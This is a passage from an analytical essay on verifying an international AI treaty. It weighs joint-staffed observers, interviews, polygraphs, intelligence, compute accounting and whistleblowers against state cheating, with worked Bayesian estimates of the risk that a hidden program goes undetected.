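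In both cases, intelligence agencies found the building and inspectors established what it was. Both sites were large construction projects that depended on specialized equipment, which gave the agencies many signs to follow. A hidden AI program with a few hundred chips in an existing office would give them far fewer. Fordow also shows that a government may know about a violation for years before it tells the inspectors.

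### Interviews and lie detectors

The IAEA also wanted to question Iranian scientists, but the Additional Protocol gives it no right of access to individuals. The Chemical Weapons Convention does let inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. The draft AI treaty would go further by having American and Chinese interviewers question people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighboring fields.

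Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If each interview took two working days, including preparation, about 45 full-time interviewers could see everyone once a year. Employing them would be cheap compared with putting a sensor on every chip.

Interviewers can test a cover story by comparing accounts. If a secret team of eight claims to have spent the year on medical imaging, an interviewer could ask each member separately which experiment failed in March, who fixed it and what they tried next. People can rehearse a cover story, but they have trouble agreeing on details they didn't rehearse. Well-briefed staff may still deceive the interviewer, who also cannot question people whose names don't appear on any list.

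The draft allows the home government to observe interviews to guard against misconduct, but an official in the room discourages honesty. In November 2002 the Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to hold private interviews, even outside the country, but many scientists at first refused to speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder present. The routine visits to a guarded building that Baker and colleagues propose would give people more privacy.

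A polygraph measures pulse, breathing and sweating while someone answers questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take the test, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that it screens people reliably. Aldrich Ames passed it twice while he was a CIA officer selling secrets to Moscow.

Even a fairly accurate test would be hard to use. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 researchers work for a secret program, and the test catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 15% of honest people. It would flag 16 liars and 747 honest people, so only about one flagged person in 48 would be lying. Scher thinks weak signals could still help investigators decide where to look next, which seems right as long as nobody treats a failed test as proof.

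Scher lists research into better lie detection among the options for verifying a treaty, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology. Their case is strong, since a dictatorship could use a reliable lie detector to find dissidents, and the people running a hidden program could use it to find an employee who was thinking of contacting the inspectors.

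### Using secret intelligence without exposing the source

Intelligence agencies do not need the host's permission. Scher suggests intercepting communications, following payments for chip rentals and hiring, and recruiting sources close to leading researchers. Agencies could also run sting operations, in which an agent poses as a recruiter for a covert project or as a buyer of unregistered chips. A few well-publicized stings might make researchers and chip dealers suspicious of genuine offers.

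Arms control treaties since the 1970s have allowed "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other remote sensing, and have banned interference with them. The draft AI treaty uses the same language. It would not give the verifying body its own spies, since no international agency has abilities comparable to those of national intelligence services, and few governments would want one to. Smaller countries would have to rely on the great powers for intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that a third country could trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each has a strong interest in catching the other. That country might still reasonably ask for evidence, given the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

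Intelligence agencies are often least willing to share the evidence itself. Releasing an intercepted call reveals which telephone the agency is tapping, and a photograph of a server room may reveal who took it. Agencies therefore share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission.

From 2005 the IAEA studied documents from member states that described Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. Those states restricted what the agency could show Iran. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not answer papers it had not seen. The agency looked for supporting evidence from other sources and did not publish its analysis until November 2011.

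The usual solution is to use a secret lead to find evidence that is safe to show. If a source names a building, analysts can check it in satellite images or delivery records and base the accusation on those. In 1993 the United States let the IAEA show its governing board classified satellite photographs of a suspected North Korean waste site. This gave away relatively little, since North Korea already knew that American satellites passed overhead. The method may not work for a small AI cluster, where the source could be the only evidence.

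If only a dozen people know a hidden site's address, asking to inspect it could be enough to get one of them arrested. A government could reduce the danger by asking to inspect several buildings at once, only one of which the source had named. The extra inspections would count toward the limit of 20 challenge inspections a year that the draft treaty sets for each country, but they would make it harder for the host to tell whether someone had talked.

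## What joint staffing adds when other measures are in place

Observers may be more useful alongside other measures than their own detection rate suggests, because they could help other people find a hidden program even if they almost never notice one themselves. If an observer reports that 40 chips left a laboratory, the people counting the country's chips can check where they went. An engineer who would never contact a foreign embassy might confide in an observer at the next desk.

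### Which measures matter most for each kind of cheating

The table gives rough judgments of how much each of six measures would help detect each of the three ways to cheat on a research exemption.

| Measure | Prohibited work inside the declared laboratory | Declared results used at an undeclared site | Hidden program with no link to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | High: they see the staff, code and results | Low: they may notice a leak or a departure | Almost none |
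| Declarations | Medium: they give observers claims to test | Low: they show who knew the method | Low: they make any large undeclared cluster a violation |
| Compute accounting | High: unlogged jobs leave chip-hours unexplained | Medium: it may show that chips are missing | Medium: it may show that chips are missing |
| Challenge inspections | Low: observers are already there | High, once someone has an address | High, once someone has an address |
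| Whistleblowers | Medium: colleagues may know | High: people at both sites know | High for large programs, low for small or disciplined ones |
| Intelligence | Low: it rarely shows what chips are computing | Medium: it may find the site or intercept the leak | High for large sites, low for small ones |

Inside the declared laboratory, observers and compute accounting provide most of the verification, and each can detect violations that the other misses. A prohibited job logged as safety research can pass the accounting check because its hours add up, but an observer who reads the code may recognize it. If a job is never logged, the observer may miss it, but the chip-hours it uses will not match any job in the log.

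When someone carries a permitted discovery to an undeclared site, whistleblowers probably matter most. The method leaves no mark on the chips that run it, but the person who passed it on and the people who received it know what happened.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective ways to detect a hidden program with no link to the laboratory. Both have limits, and someone still has to enter the building to check what computations run there. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and spies can show the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investments in chips and power, but can't reliably show what computations it runs.

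### A combined example

Bayes' theorem works for several measures as it does for one. If the measures succeed or fail independently, the chance that a hidden program escapes them all is the product of its chances of escaping each:

m = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃)

P(hidden program | no alarm) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

In this example, 200 of 1,000 hosts have hidden programs, so p is 20%, and honest hosts never set off an alarm. All the detection rates below are invented.

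| Measures in place | Hidden programs missed, out of 200 | Chance that a host with no alarm has one |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting (50%) and whistleblowers (40%) | 60 | 7.0% |
| The same, plus observers who detect 5% | 57 | 6.7% |
| Observers (5%) who also raise accounting to 65% and whistleblowing to 50% | 33 | 4.0% |

Observers expose only three more hidden programs if they work separately from the other measures, but they help to expose 27 more if they strengthen those measures. Better accounting and more reports by insiders expose about 25 of the 27, and the observers detect the rest themselves.

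Observers could plausibly improve the accounting because they can check the laboratory's records continuously. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. An observer could compare the register with the racks on any day between updates, and would know whether chips listed as broken had failed.

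Observers could encourage whistleblowing by explaining to staff what counts as a violation and whom to tell. Baker and colleagues point out that the potential witnesses include people on a lawful project that managers have altered to hide an unlawful one. These people may have noticed something odd without knowing why it mattered.

Nobody has measured how much observers would improve accounting or whistleblowing. If they raised accounting only to 55% and whistleblowing only to 42%, the remaining risk would be 5.8%, a modest improvement on 7.0%.

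The benefit would also be uneven, because observers can do little about a program that bought its chips separately and recruited elsewhere. Suppose half of the 200 programs have a link to the declared laboratory. For those programs, observers raise the detection rate to 80% for accounting and 60% for whistleblowing, and detect 10% directly. For the other half, the rates stay at 50%, 40% and zero. The average rates are the same as in the last row of the table, but the verifier now misses about 37 programs, 30 of which have no link to the laboratory, and the remaining risk is 4.4%.

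### When the measures fail together

Multiplying the chances of escaping each measure is valid only if evading one doesn't make it easier to evade another. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that the layers based on people also protect the technical ones. To defeat a chip's security features, a state needs experts to find a flaw and perhaps technicians to tamper with the hardware, and any of them might report it. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier might be able to give most of the leading researchers a chance to report.

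If that is right, evading one measure may expose a state to another, and the simple calculation is too pessimistic. But a competent state would plan a single deception to defeat all the measures. The same security service could buy the chips through a front company, choose loyal staff and give everyone a consistent cover story. Three of the six layers depend largely on people revealing something, so the same loyal staff could defeat all three.

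Connecting observers to the other measures also creates a new way for all the measures to fail together. If accountants rely on the observers' records and employees take their concerns to the observers, a host can weaken all three measures by bugging the observers' office or showing them false books.

The next table shows how much this could matter. The average detection rates are the same in every column. In the middle column, a quarter of hidden programs are so well hidden that no measure detects them, and the rest are easier to detect, which keeps the averages the same. The last column is the extreme case, in which any program that evades the best measure evades them all.

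| Measures in place | Risk left if failures are independent | If a quarter of programs evade everything | If only the best measure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and whistleblowers | 7.0% | 8.4% | 11.1% |
| Plus observers who detect 5% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Observers who also strengthen the others | 4.0% | 6.6% | 8.0% |

Observers who strengthen the other measures reduce the risk in every column, but when failures coincide it stays at 6.6% or higher. If a quarter of programs evade every existing measure, improving those measures can't bring the risk below 5.9%. To get lower, the verifier would need a measure that fails for different reasons. Satellite images are a good candidate for large sites, because they don't depend on the host's records or on anyone's willingness to talk.

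The host can also expel observers, which it can't do to satellites. It is most likely to expel them when suspicion is rising and their evidence matters most, as North Korea did with its nuclear inspectors in 2002.

Expelling observers is evidence of a hidden program. If 30% of cheating hosts would expel observers during some period but only 3% of honest ones would, an expulsion raises the probability of a hidden program from 20% to 71%. In a diplomatic crisis, honest hosts might expel foreigners too. If 10% of them did, the probability would rise only to 43%, which is alarming but hard to act on. After an expulsion, the other measures would return to their detection rates without joint staffing, or lower if the verifier had let its own chip accountants go.

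The draft treaty bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility. This protects the laboratory's secrets, but if observers were expelled, they would have to leave their evidence behind. One solution would be to deposit hashes of the logs in another country every week. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about the laboratory's work, but if inspectors returned, they could tell whether anyone had changed the logs.

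### Terms that would connect observers to other measures

In the worked example, observers help mainly by improving accounting and whistleblowing, so their terms of access should support both. An observer who is allowed to read training code but not delivery records could check declared research but would be almost no help in finding missing chips.

Observers would need records of staff movements and of every chip that arrives, fails or leaves, as well as logs of what the chips do. The draft suggests monitoring where researchers work after they leave restricted fields. An observer could make that monitoring much more specific, because the observer knows what each researcher can do. If three engineers who know how to run very large training jobs leave in the same month, and employment records show that all three joined a shipping company, someone outside the laboratory can find out whether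 the company has any use for those skills. A rival government could use a list of these people and their skills to recruit or threaten them, so the verifying body would need strict limits on who sees it.

Private contact with employees is hard to arrange because everyone in an office can see who talks to the foreign observer. Observers might do best to tell staff about the guarded meeting places and outside reporting channels, and leave sensitive conversations to the people who run those. Observers would also need permission to pass on unconfirmed remarks in confidence. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI restrict what it may publish from conversations with staff. That is reasonable for a public report, but it would be a serious handicap if the restriction also covered confidential leads.

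An anomaly in the laboratory must also be able to trigger an inspection elsewhere. Under the draft, the auditors' findings would go into reports for the Executive Council. If an observer found 100 chips missing, the other government could ask for an explanation. The host would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. If the explanation was poor, the Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving it. This is fast by the standards of arms control, but the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, and both the inspected and the requesting country must approve the inspectors.

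A stronger rule would list specific anomalies in advance, such as a registered chip that nobody can produce or a specialist whose stated employer has no record of them. If the host could not explain one within five days, the other party would get an inspection, without a vote, at a site of its choice. Governments would probably resist this, partly because honest hosts would face inspections too. In the worked example, if each of the three measures gave a false alarm for 5% of honest hosts, 114 of the 800 honest hosts would set off at least one alarm, compared with 167 of the 200 cheating hosts.

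Many of those cases should have simple explanations. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that recommends a permanent expert commission to settle ambiguities promptly. They suggest partial penalties for a state that keeps producing ambiguous incidents, so that it can't build a serious violation out of many small, deniable ones.

Observers' reports should state what the observers did not see, including which outside measures were missing. If a report says that observers found no violation but also that the country has no chip register, the government will find it harder to quote the report as proof of good behavior.

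### The argument for starting with observers

Governments and companies can place observers quickly. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan 2026) reported Amodei's offer on September 12, and about nine weeks later OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors. Technical measures will take much longer. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that secure features for monitoring chips remotely would need another two to five years of development. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

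People can fill some of that gap. The draft treaty relies on inspectors with continuing physical access to chips until better technology is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that whistleblower programs and interviews could be ready in less than a year, so observers could start working with them soon.

Early observers would also develop skills that hardly anyone has now. Inspectors in Iraq walked through an enrichment plant without recognizing it, and an inspector new to AI could just as easily miss a disguised training run. The company arrangements of 2026 already show where access breaks down. For example, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on how it divided its computing power.

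The claim that observers build trust is weaker. Working together for years could give two governments reliable contacts and a habit of answering questions, which would help when an anomaly appeared. But that trust should not extend to what the host does outside the laboratory.

### The argument that observers provide cover

Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on banking regulation, doubts that Amodei's evaluators resemble bank supervisors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting, Hill noted that supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators can only investigate and report. If a company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, Hill said, they look much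 like an internal compliance department. Hill thinks AI companies seem to want someone to look inside and tell the public that all is well.

That description is a little unfair to METR, which has criticized Anthropic in public. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto but said they can document risks that developers missed and force an informed decision before release. Hill also acknowledged that stronger powers have not made bank supervision reliable. Supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, and critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks.

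The cover that observers provide could be more dangerous between states. A government that wants to avoid a chip register could offer observers instead, and point to their clean reports whenever anyone asked for more. In the worked example, with observers in place, whistleblowing at 50% and no compute accounting, the verifier would miss 95 of the 200 hidden programs, leaving a 10.6% risk of a hidden program when no alarm is raised. With accounting and whistleblowing but no observers, the risk would be 7.0%. On these figures, observers would reduce overall detection if accepting them had more than about a 43% chance of leading governments to abandon accounting they would otherwise have adopted.

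If governments were never going to adopt accounting, adding observers would reduce the risk from 13.0% with whistleblowers alone to 10.6%. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on what governments would do without observers, and the nuclear record gives some support to both sides. The IAEA did little about undeclared sites until the scandal over Iraq, but by then it had trained inspectors and a legal framework on which to build stronger rules.

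Governments can pursue different kinds of measures at the same time. IFP recommends that the United States build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data center now, and that its intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring foreign computing. That work mostly requires chip engineers and intelligence analysts, so it would take few staff from observer programs, though it might take money and political attention from them.

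Negotiators could also have an earlier agreement on observers expire unless governments registered their chip clusters by a fixed date. The draft treaty sets a similar deadline of 120 days after it enters into force. The threat of expiry would be credible only if the government demanding the registers was willing to lose its observers. Even then, a host that had accepted observers to gain time might welcome their departure.
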